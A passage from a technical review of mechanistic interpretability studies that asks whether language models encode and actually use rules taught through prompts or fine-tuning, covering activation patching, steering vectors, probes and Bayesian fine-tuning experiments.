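of the effect. That sounds high, but 0.56 is still positive, so on average "6" remained slightly ahead of "7". Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, which by the same arithmetic puts "7" just in front.

Copying may also play a larger part than the account suggests. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B did better when the correct answer appeared somewhere in the examples. Ye and colleagues say this may mean the two models rely more on copying than on function induction, but that the point needs more rigorous analysis.

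### The same heads in other tasks

To test whether the mechanism serves more than off-by-one addition, Ye and colleagues ablated the same six heads in four other tasks: off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted forward one letter, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet, and addition in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially in all four tasks, dropping to 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on the cipher. Ablating the three weaker heads as well brought both to about zero. The heads therefore seem to handle shifts along ordered sequences of numbers or letters.

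Base-8 addition is different because the ordinary sum only sometimes needs adjusting. The researchers tested Gemma-2 9B on three kinds of sum, using 100 prompts for each kind and 32 examples in each prompt.

| Kind of sum | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Changed the right digits | Left the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, as in 60+16 | 76 | 76 | none needed | 93 |
| Units carry only in base 8, as in 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16 | 68 |
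| Units carry in both bases, as in 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14 | 83 |

When the six heads were ablated, the model left the ordinary answer unchanged in all 300 cases. The heads are therefore responsible for the adjustments, including the wrong ones. But the adjustments only loosely match the cases where base 8 requires them, and the model mostly fails to adjust when it should. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can learn "add two" from examples but struggles to learn when to apply it.

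### Separating a condition from its answer word

A prompt can also state the condition outright. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. To answer, a model has to test whether the number is above 5 and then choose the corresponding word.

As in the zarn example, a patch that changes the answer might have carried over either the condition or the word. Thavarasa and Sukumar distinguish these possibilities by using donors in which the rule's two words are swapped. They call this a four-donor design, counting the base prompt as a donor.

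| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Its own answer | Base answer after the patch, if the layer carries the condition | Base answer after the patch, if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog | – | – |
| Outcome donor | above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 2 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor | above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
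| Combined donor | above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 2 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The combined donor gives the most informative result. Both it and the base prompt lead to "dog" on their own. If the patch carries over only the information that the condition is false, the later layers still have access to the base prompt's rule, under which "false" means "cat". The patched model should then answer "cat", which neither prompt produces by itself, much as patching the network that adds three numbers should produce 12.

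The researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. They counted a changed answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability. They used only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly.

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the switch is abrupt. At layers 20 to 22, the combined donor changed the answer in 97% to 100% of cases, and the mapping donor never changed it. At layer 23, the mapping donor changed it in 99% of cases, and the combined donor never did. The last position thus carries the truth of the condition up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23. Separate patches at the number's position had their largest effect around layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20. The model apparently tests the condition at the number's position and then moves the result to the end of the prompt.

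Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and with prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated everything except the numerals and the answer words. Before running the 18 combinations, they decided that a combination would pass if, at the layer where the outcome donor changed the most answers, the combined donor changed at least 60% of answers and the mapping donor at most 20%. Seventeen passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly failed because the combined donor changed 57% of answers.

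That failure probably reflects a weakness in the criterion more than anything about Tamil. The outcome donor changes the answer whether a layer carries the condition or the answer word, so it is a poor way to locate where the word replaces the condition. In Qwen3-8B it changed at least 95% of answers from layer 23 onwards, so one or two items could decide which layer had the largest effect. Tamil passes at layer 23. The larger Gemma and Qwen3-8B also lack the abrupt switch. The condition is clearest several layers before the answer word takes over, and the combined donor's effect fades in between.

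The researchers also tried a rule with three answers, to separate losing one answer from gaining another. The rule assigned a different word ("dog", "cat" or "cow") to low, middle and high numbers, and the donors rotated the words instead of swapping them. Gemma-3-4B again followed the condition in the middle layers, with the same switch at layer 23. Replacing the animals with "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve" did not change the results, and neither did using two-token answers such as "snow leopard".

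There is weaker evidence that the result extends to other conditions. Gemma-3-4B also followed rules with thresholds of 3 and 7, a rule about whether a number is in the set {2, 3, 5, 7} and a rule about vowels. For each rule, patching at some layer changed every answer. But the researchers tested these rules with only the outcome donor, which does not distinguish the condition from the word. For two of the rules, patches changed the most answers at layer 27 or 29, where the model already carries the word under the original rule.

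Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that the patch might have carried over the number rather than "false", because the number was also small when the condition was false. Later layers could then have compared the number with 5. Patching between prompts with different thresholds would distinguish the two explanations, but they did not run this test. If the base rule said "greater than 1", a donor with the number 2 and a threshold of 5 should produce "cat" if the patch carries "false", and "dog" if it carries the number. A later comparison looks unlikely in Gemma-3-4B, because the answer word appears just one layer after the patch. It is harder to rule out in Qwen3-8B, where seven layers lie between them.

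### Is there a reusable representation of the choice?

The second half of the task is to turn "true" or "false" into a word. A model might do this in a general way, for instance with one representation for "use the first word in the rule" and another for "use the second", whatever the words are. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for such a representation at the layer where each model first carries the answer word. They trained a subspace of one to eight directions so that swapping the activations within it between prompts would exchange "dog" and "cat".

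On new prompts with the same two answer words, the intervention's interchange accuracy was 1.00 in all three models. When applied unchanged to prompts whose answer words were "fox" and "owl", it succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. Without this second test, the perfect score could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a general mechanism for choosing between a rule's two outcomes.

Training on a single pair of words may give the search no reason to find anything general, so Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a subspace for Gemma-3-4B on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together. A single direction was enough to score 1.00 on both pairs, but transfer to "fox/owl" was still below 1%. Transfer to "flag/approve" ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the number of directions. The researchers attribute this transfer to the similarity between "flag" and "block" and between "approve" and "allow".

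In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace trained on English prompts still swapped "dog" and "cat" at least 97% of the time in Tamil and Chinese prompts. So it seems to represent something like "dog rather than cat" in any language, and not which branch of the rule applies.

The model still uses the link between conditions and words, since after the combined donor's patch the later layers turn "false" into "cat", as the base prompt's rule requires. But the researchers haven't found a portable representation of that link. Attention heads might fetch the right word from the rule or the examples each time, without any general code for "first word" or "second word". When the researchers patched heads instead of subspaces, they found no heads devoted to the choice. In Qwen3-8B, the six heads that best transferred the mapping donor's answer were also the six that best transferred the outcome donor's, in the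 same order. Alternatively, a portable representation might exist at another position or in a form that a linear subspace can't capture.

On this evidence, a model can compute whether a newly stated rule's condition holds and use the result whichever words the rule attaches to it. The representation of the outcome that researchers can manipulate, however, remains tied to particular words. Thavarasa and Sukumar expect this difference to matter for anyone trying to control a model by intervening on its internals. They predict that an intervention on the condition in "if the request asks for medical advice, refuse" should keep working if the prompt says "decline" instead of "refuse", while an intervention on the action probably would not. They have not tested this on such instructions.

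### Replacing the whole task

When a prompt gives only examples, a model has to infer the task as well as apply it. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the inferred task occupies a small part of the residual stream in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of one of 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. At layer 30 of 32, they looked for the directions in which activations varied most consistently with the correct answers, and kept 73 out of a possible 4,096.

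They then ran prompts whose examples no longer followed a consistent relation and restored activations from prompts with intact examples. Accuracy was 40.0% with nothing restored and 66.0% with intact examples. Restoring only the 73 dimensions raised it to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Restoring the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

The researchers also swapped one task for another. Suppose the examples in a prompt ask for capitals and the last item is France. Patching in the subspace from a prompt that asks for France's official language should change the answer from "Paris" to "French". Across their pairs of relations, these swaps produced the other relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for one estimated from unrelated relations and 2.5% with no patch. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results with a subspace of only 45 dimensions.

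These controls show that the directions matter, but not that they represent the task. Layer 30 is close to the end of the network, and the researchers found the directions by relating activations to the output vectors of correct answers. Since both prompts are about the same item, the patch may carry the finished answer "French" rather than the task. A donor prompt about Japan would help distinguish these possibilities, because the model should still answer "French" if the patch carries "give the official language", but "Japanese" if it carries the answer.

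The same doubt applies to a second experiment, which comes closer to testing a taught rule. Examples such as "water → eau" implied that the model should answer in French, and other prompts did the same for Spanish. Swapping a 92-dimensional subspace between the two kinds of prompt changed the language of the answer about two thirds of the time in each direction, while swapping everything outside it never did. However, a model that can already answer in both languages only has to select one, which is easier than learning that 3+3 is 7.

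### Where the examples and the question take effect

Patching heads one at a time gives some idea of when a model reads the examples and when it applies them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, did this with a reverse-dictionary task, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must supply "moon". With 24 examples, Llama-3.1 70B was right 88% of the time. The researchers put mismatched text in one part of the prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the intact prompt, and measured how much more probable the correct word became. They used a permutation test to screen out heads whose effects could be due to chance.

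When the mismatch was in the examples, the important heads were concentrated in layers 17 to 40 of 80. Before about layer 38, these heads attended mostly to the examples. When the mismatch was in the question, the important heads came later, starting around layer 33. The last group, in layers 79 and 80, probably turns the result into a specific word. The model therefore seems to extract the relevant information from the examples in the first half of the network and mainly process the question after that.

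Xu and colleagues also identified a subspace of about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions that persists from the middle layers almost to the end. Restoring it at the best layer recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the examples were wrong, 88% when the words were wrong and 98% when the question was wrong. Restoring random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. Removing the identified subspace at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1, which more than halves its probability, but performance did not collapse, so the model doesn't depend on this subspace alone.

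A patch at the rule's position can come too late, because information moves to later positions as the layers proceed. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. In a prompt that included "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation at "happy" with the activation at "great" from another prompt, then asked "Is Dave great?" GPT-2's answers matched the altered rule about 50% of the time when the patch was in the first layer, but only about 5% by layer 6 of 12. Testing only the later layers would have suggested that the model does not use the rule, although information about the rule had probably already moved to later positions.

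For rules of the form "All blue things are nice", the match never fell below about 40% in any layer. Chauhan and colleagues take this to mean that the models keep returning to such rules throughout the network. But after the last attention layer, a change at "nice" can no longer reach the position where the model answers, so the patch can't have caused the 40% match there. That match more likely reflects how often the model would have given that answer anyway, out of the three it could choose from. Chauhan and colleagues also say it is hard to know whether their results concern reasoning or just the processing of words.

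Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and questions with one-word answers, and there are signs that model size affects the results. In the reverse-dictionary task, the subspace had a clear advantage over random ones in Llama-3.1 70B, a smaller advantage in most of the other models, and often none in Qwen2.5 3B. Nobody outside the companies that own the strongest current models can patch their activations, so we don't know whether those models handle a newly taught rule the same way.

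## Can a model encode a new rule without using it?

When researchers altered the representations of "add one" and the dog-or-cat condition, the models' answers changed, so the models were using those representations. But a model can clearly encode new information from a prompt and then fail to use it when a question requires it. The main evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary words stand for places on a hidden grid.

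### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They place 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and generate a random walk, which starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. The prompt contains only the resulting list, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and the model has to continue with a neighbour of the last word. The words' meanings give no hint of their positions, so the model can learn the layout only from the walk.

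As the walk gets longer, the activations for the words come to mirror the grid. Lepori and colleagues replicated this finding in four open models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13B, with grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They averaged each word's activations over a stretch of the walk and computed two measures. One is the normalised Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

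Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls when the activations of neighbours move closer together relative to those of other pairs. The other measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between them on the grid. With longer walks, the energy generally fell and the correlation rose, though in some models the pattern later faded.

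### Two tasks that need the grid

Lepori and colleagues first varied where the walk appeared. In one version, they wrote the walk into the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, they put the walk in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. For each model and layout, they used 1,000 random placements of the words and a walk length at which the activations mirrored the layout well.

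The models usually gave a valid neighbour when continuing a walk in their own reply, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message. Poorer encoding does not explain the difference, because the two measures of encoding were about equal in both versions and slightly better for the user's message. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 steps didn't help.

The second task comes closer to teaching a rule. After the walk, the prompt gives examples that pair a word with the word two steps below it, without stating the rule, and then asks about a new word. The walk never moves directly between words two steps apart, so the model has to combine steps. The models did best on the four-by-four grid, where they reached about 40% for both "one step down" and "two steps down".

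Even 40% accuracy is weak evidence that the models used the grid. For "one step down", a model that picked at random among the words next to the given one in the walk would be right 33% of the time. For "two steps down", a model could do equally well by elimination. The six examples in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, so a random guess among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

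Some models could infer the rule from a few examples and apply it when they had the grid's layout in plain text. Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates and gave the same kind of examples as before, and these models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. A simple failure to learn the rule therefore can't explain their earlier scores.

The researchers also found that the activations of the words in the examples matched the grid less closely than those of the same words in the walk. The model may therefore fail to use the layout because too little of it reaches the positions where the model needs it.

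### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues gave the second task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out intermediate reasoning before answering. With walks of 1,500 steps, some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so they too could infer the rule. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size.

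Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't show how the replacements would do. They are also weaker evidence about inert representations than the results from open models. The researchers had no access to the activations, so they couldn't tell whether a model that answered wrongly had encoded the grid but not used it, or had never encoded it properly.

### What happens when researchers erase the grid

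Even for the open models, Lepori and colleagues only compared what the activations encoded with how the models answered, without altering the representation of the grid. When a model encodes the layout clearly but answers wrongly, its later layers may not have used the layout, or they may have used it but misapplied the rule. An intervention can distinguish these cases. If the model doesn't use the layout, erasing it should not change the answers. A more demanding test would patch in the layout from another walk, in which the same words occupy different places on the grid. If the model uses the layout, it should then answer with the word two steps down on the patched-in grid.

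Other researchers have intervened on models performing the simpler task of predicting the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that a model can do this task without any map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and the prediction will be valid because a walk moves only between neighbours. Induction heads do this copying with help from previous-token heads.

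Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and normally assigns about 90% probability to valid next words. This fell to about 40% when Arditi disabled the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Disabling 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%. Disabling the previous-token heads also removed the grid pattern in the activations, but disabling the induction heads did not.

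Arditi therefore suggests that the pattern is a by-product. Previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour, so neighbours end up with similar activations. Starting with 16 random vectors and adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce a recognisable grid.

If the pattern were only a by-product, erasing it should not worsen the model's predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid pattern from the same model. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 89.7%. Ransome concludes that the model uses the pattern, though not exclusively. However, the directions that spread the 16 words into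 a grid also help to tell them apart, so some of the drop may come from the model confusing the words, which removing a random subspace doesn't control for.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to change the model's representation of the layout rather than remove it. They used walks on a grid and on a ring that ended at the same word, and measured whether the model preferred the word's neighbours on the grid or on the ring. Patching the last position's activations from one walk into the other at layer 30 of 32 moved the preference 98.7% of the way to the donor walk's, but a patch that late probably carries the finished prediction. Steering the model by adding the average difference between grid and ring activations is more informative. It moved the preference 9% of the way at the difference's natural size and 45% at five times that size. Random vectors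 of equal size and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the layout work in parallel.

For the harder task, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, both improved the models' answers and intervened. They placed up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples and placement of words. Accuracy on a two-step rule rose on all five layouts in all three Qwen3 models they examined most closely. Neither the Dirichlet energy nor the accuracy of a probe for neighbouring words changed much, so the models had apparently encoded the layout about equally well regardless of the number of demonstrations.

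Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions their probe used to decode the layout, retrained the probe, and erased again to remove what was left. This lowered the probability of the correct answer more than removing random directions did, and the gap was wider with demonstrations than without. They describe the model's use of the layout as greater with demonstrations but still partial. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule out damage to other information the task needs, and they acknowledge that the model also learns shortcuts from the demonstrations, such as eliminating words already used. Still, the result suggests that a prompt can lead a model to use a representation that was mostly unused, without making that representation any clearer.

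### How a probe and an intervention can disagree

Darade and Thorat trained small arithmetic networks to extract digits. Probes at the token for the digit position $D$ recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly, but patching in the same networks showed that the output positions took only $D$ from that token.

Both findings can be true because an attention head passes on only part of the information in an activation. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, $W_V$, and moves the result, $W_V h$. If the directions that encode the quotient contribute almost nothing to this product, the head moves almost no information about the quotient. A probe can still read the quotient easily from the same activation because its own weights are trained to find it. The keys that determine how much attention a position receives can omit the quotient in the same way.

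The timing also counts against the quotient. The probes decoded it best at layer 2 (of layers 0 to 9), though they could already decode it fairly well before that. Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to the token, first in the last layer and then in progressively more of the layers before it.

| Layers in which the output positions could not read the token | Correct answers |
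|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91% |
| 1 to 9 | 35% |
| 0 to 9 | 32% |

The largest drop came with layer 1, where attention reads the token's activation after layer 0. The output positions had therefore received most of the information they needed before the quotient was clearest.

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that could keep accuracy high. About a fifth of the possible routes were enough for 93% accuracy, and these routes carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly separately to the output positions. The quotient at the $D$ token may just be a side effect of mixing the three inputs, since probes could recover much of it even from untrained networks.

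### When a vector works but no answer is readable

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where steering works but decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors for 12 familiar tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf added the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then did the task.

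To see whether the answer was already readable, Nadaf applied the logit lens to the same kind of prompt without the vector. This standard method puts an activation from an intermediate layer through the model's final step, as if the network ended there. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if the answer's first token was among its top ten predictions in more than 10% of cases, and the vector as successful if the model answered correctly with it in more than 10% of cases.

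| | Vector produces the answer | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

In most of the mismatches, the vector succeeded and the lens failed, the reverse of what Nadaf had expected. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the capital-city vector at layer 4 produced correct answers in up to 88% of cases, while the lens found the capital in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

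The gap is probably smaller than it looks. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction, so a low score there means that the model wasn't about to output the capital before Nadaf added the vector. Even with the vector added, the lens score reached only 7.8%, while 88% of answers were correct, probably because the two were scored differently. An answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas a lens reading counted only if the capital's first token was among the top ten candidates for the next token.

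Nadaf also closed five of the ten gaps with a more flexible probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answers. For capitals, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 40% of the time, compared with about 13% after training on shuffled labels. For the colours of objects, the same kind of probe scored 82% to 88%, but training on shuffled labels gave equal or higher scores because a few colours cover most objects, so Nadaf didn't count those results as successes.

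In the five remaining cases, no reader recovered the answer. Nadaf argues that this is because the vectors encode instructions, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. In support of this, applying the model's final step directly to the vectors mostly gave meaningless word fragments, even for tasks where the vectors worked over 90% of the time. An experimenter who looks for a taught rule by reading out its answers could miss it for the same reason.

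### Stable representations and the ones that drive answers

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a model uses whichever representation captures a rule most cleanly. They studied seven relations, including "opposite of" and "cause of", in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions in English.

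They then ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking used activation patching to measure how much each head helped restore the correct answer, and its top heads supplied the function vectors. The second measured how similar a head's outputs were across prompts that shared a relation, whatever their format, and its top heads supplied what Opiełka and colleagues call concept vectors. The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any model, and the two top-five lists shared none. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions.

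The difference appeared when the researchers added the vectors to prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B ranked the French translation above "sweet", which it gave a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most with each "opposite" vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
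|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors encoded the prompt format as well as the relation, while the concept vectors still made the English opposite more likely. But the concept vectors had little effect in prompts without examples, and patching the attention heads they came from did not restore a task when the examples were scrambled. Patching between formats again identified the function-vector heads.

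Opiełka and colleagues infer that concept vectors can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't start the task. The attention heads that produce these vectors might recognise the relation while other heads carry it out, or they might be a backup that the model rarely uses. The relations were all familiar, but a researcher testing a newly taught rule could have the same problem. If they select the representation that is most stable across wordings, they may alter one that contributes little to the answers.

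## Does fine-tuning install a rule that the model acts on?

A fine-tuned model answers without instructions or examples of the rule in its prompt. Whatever it learned is in its weights, and it had many chances during training to memorise answers instead of learning a rule.

### Grammars that count words

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of trained rules. It examined a claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones. The researchers trained GPT-2 small from scratch on English altered to follow unnatural grammars. In one, verbs lose their endings and a marker for singular or plural appears four words later, so the singular marker in "He clean his very messy bookshelf" comes after "bookshelf". Another puts the marker four tokens after the verb instead of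 four words, and in a control version the marker directly follows the verb.

The researchers then patched activations from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, and checked whether the plural marker became the more probable marker. In all three languages, interchange accuracy was high at the subject's position up to about layer 3, and at the last position before the marker in later layers. The control model reached nearly 100% sooner than the others.

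So the models used the subject's number to choose the marker, but ordinary English requires that too. The new part of the grammar was the count of four, which these patches didn't test. Testing it would mean altering whatever represents the distance from the verb and checking whether the model then predicts the marker earlier or later.

Later work has also weakened the paper's claim that counting rules are harder to learn. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports Hunter's objection that the counting grammars also separate the marker from its verb, which could itself slow learning. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that the contrast between possible and impossible languages does not hold across languages. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), larger models learned impossible languages as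 long as the alteration preserved the meaning.

### Teaching Bayes' rule with flight recommendations

Experimenters have more to alter when a rule has an intermediate step. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) devised a task with such a rule in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. The user has fixed preferences about the four features but never states them.

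The best strategy is to assign a probability to every possible set of preferences and update it after each round by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid D_i) \propto P(c_i \mid O_i, \theta)\; P(\theta \mid D_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of preferences, $D_i$ is the evidence from the first $i$ rounds, $O_i$ is the set of flights in round $i$, and $c_i$ is the user's choice. The new belief in $\theta$ is proportional to the old belief times the probability that a user with those preferences would choose $c_i$. If the user picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops, a preference for few stops becomes more probable and a preference for low prices less so. The assistant then recommends the flight $o$ with the highest expected utility:

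$$EU(o) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D_i)\,(o \cdot \theta)$$

The product $o \cdot \theta$ measures how well the flight's features suit the preferences $\theta$.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on two kinds of conversation. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the recommendations of a program that follows the Bayesian strategy exactly, which are often wrong in early rounds. Training on the program's recommendations worked better. By the fifth round, Gemma-2 9B picked the right flight 76% of the time after this training, compared with 61% after training on the correct answers and 37% before any fine-tuning. The program itself is right 81% of the time. The researchers had expected this result, because imitating the program should teach a model to stay uncertain while it has little evidence. The correct answer in the first round depends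 on preferences the model can't yet know.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models had learned the procedure or only its results. They set four increasingly difficult requirements: the model should recommend what the program recommends, encode the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it recommends a flight, and turn them into a choice as the expected-utility formula does.

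The Bayes-trained Gemma agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers and 33% expected by chance. Under Bayes' rule, the order of earlier rounds should not matter, and changing it made no significant difference to either model. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. For the answer-trained model, these averages were closer together, at 48% and 26%.

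The researchers then trained probes to read the program's beliefs from the models' activations. They scored the probes by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the decoded probabilities equal the program's. From the middle layers onwards, the divergence for the belief held before the last round fell to 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained one. In the original model, it stayed near the score for treating all preferences as equally likely, which is 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the feature. But within the fine-tuned models, choices were no closer to the program's when the belief was decoded more accurately, so the probes did not show whether the models used these beliefs.

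### Injecting a belief

To find out, Tsvilodub and colleagues built a vector for each of eight beliefs, such as that the user strongly prefers long flights. Each vector $v$ was the average activation over the 500 training conversations in which the program held that belief most strongly. The researchers mixed it half and half with the model's own activation,

$$h' = 0.5\,h + 0.5\,v$$

at the user's feedback in round four and at the next 32 tokens, in eight consecutive layers. They also gave the program the same belief and recorded its new recommendation for round five.

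The program changed its recommendation in about a third of the test conversations. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model switched to the same new flight in those conversations and how often it kept its own recommendation in the rest, so a model that ignores the edit scores 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained one 0.52.

Random vectors of the same size changed very few recommendations, and the Bayes-trained model scored between 0.76 and 0.81 for each of the eight beliefs, which lead to different flight choices. A general disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The vector also can't simply encode a finished answer, because it is an average over conversations with different flights.

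The table shows a preliminary test on 200 conversations, in which the vector for one belief completely replaced the model's activations. Smaller edits had much less effect.

| Tokens edited after the feedback | Layers edited | Switched as predicted | Stayed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 94% |
| 4 | 8 | 28% | 98% |
| 32 | 1 | 60% | 89% |
| 32 | 8 | 96% | 77% |

The researchers infer that the model spreads the belief over many positions and layers. If an edit covers only a few of them, later computation can still use the old belief from the rest. The largest edit also changed many recommendations that should have stayed the same, so the main experiment used half strength, which gave 82% and 85% in the preliminary test.

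Another experiment suggests why the belief is so spread out. A model could revise a stored belief after every round, or it could gather the evidence from all rounds when recommending a flight. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the conversation to allow only one of these routes at a time. Agreement with the program fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only gather evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only pass information from round to round. The model seems to rely more on gathering evidence at the end, though neither route alone maintained the original agreement.

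### Exchanging beliefs between the models

The answer-trained model may have scored 0.52 because it doesn't use its beliefs, or because it uses them but they are too poor to produce the right changes. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers injected each model's vectors into the other. The Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised the answer-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the answer-trained model's beliefs lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61.

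The quality of the beliefs therefore matters, and the answer-trained model can use a good belief to some extent. It still falls well short of 0.77, which suggests that it also makes less use of its beliefs. This second conclusion is less certain because the researchers chose the edit's layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model. A vector from one model also may not fit the other perfectly, even though both started from the same weights.

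Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. When the researchers put the beliefs decoded by the probes into the expected-utility formula, the resulting recommendations agreed with the program 86% of the time for the Bayes-trained model, slightly more than the model's own recommendations did (84%). For the answer-trained model, agreement was 78%, compared with 69% for its own recommendations, so it encodes useful information that its recommendations don't reflect. The researchers did this calculation outside the network, so it doesn't show that either model computes expected utilities internally.

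Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained model meets the requirements for behaviour and representation, and partly meets those for use and computation. The answer-trained model meets only the first two. They say this pattern holds across the models they tested, but the causal evidence varies between models. Injecting beliefs worked less well in Llama-3.1 8B than in Gemma, and hardly at all in Qwen-2.5 7B, although Bayesian training had improved Qwen's recommendations too.

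Even in Gemma, the injection tests only the step from belief to choice, whereas Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change belief. To test whether the model follows the rule, one could inject a belief before the round-four feedback and check whether the model combines it with the new evidence as the rule requires.

### When training adds a constant vector

Fine-tuned models sometimes appear to have learned a general rule that no training example stated. After training on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as $f(x) = 3x + 2$, a model may be able to describe the function in words. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that training often produces this ability by doing something close to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal representations.

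They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer then computes

$$(W + BA)\,x = Wx + BAx$$

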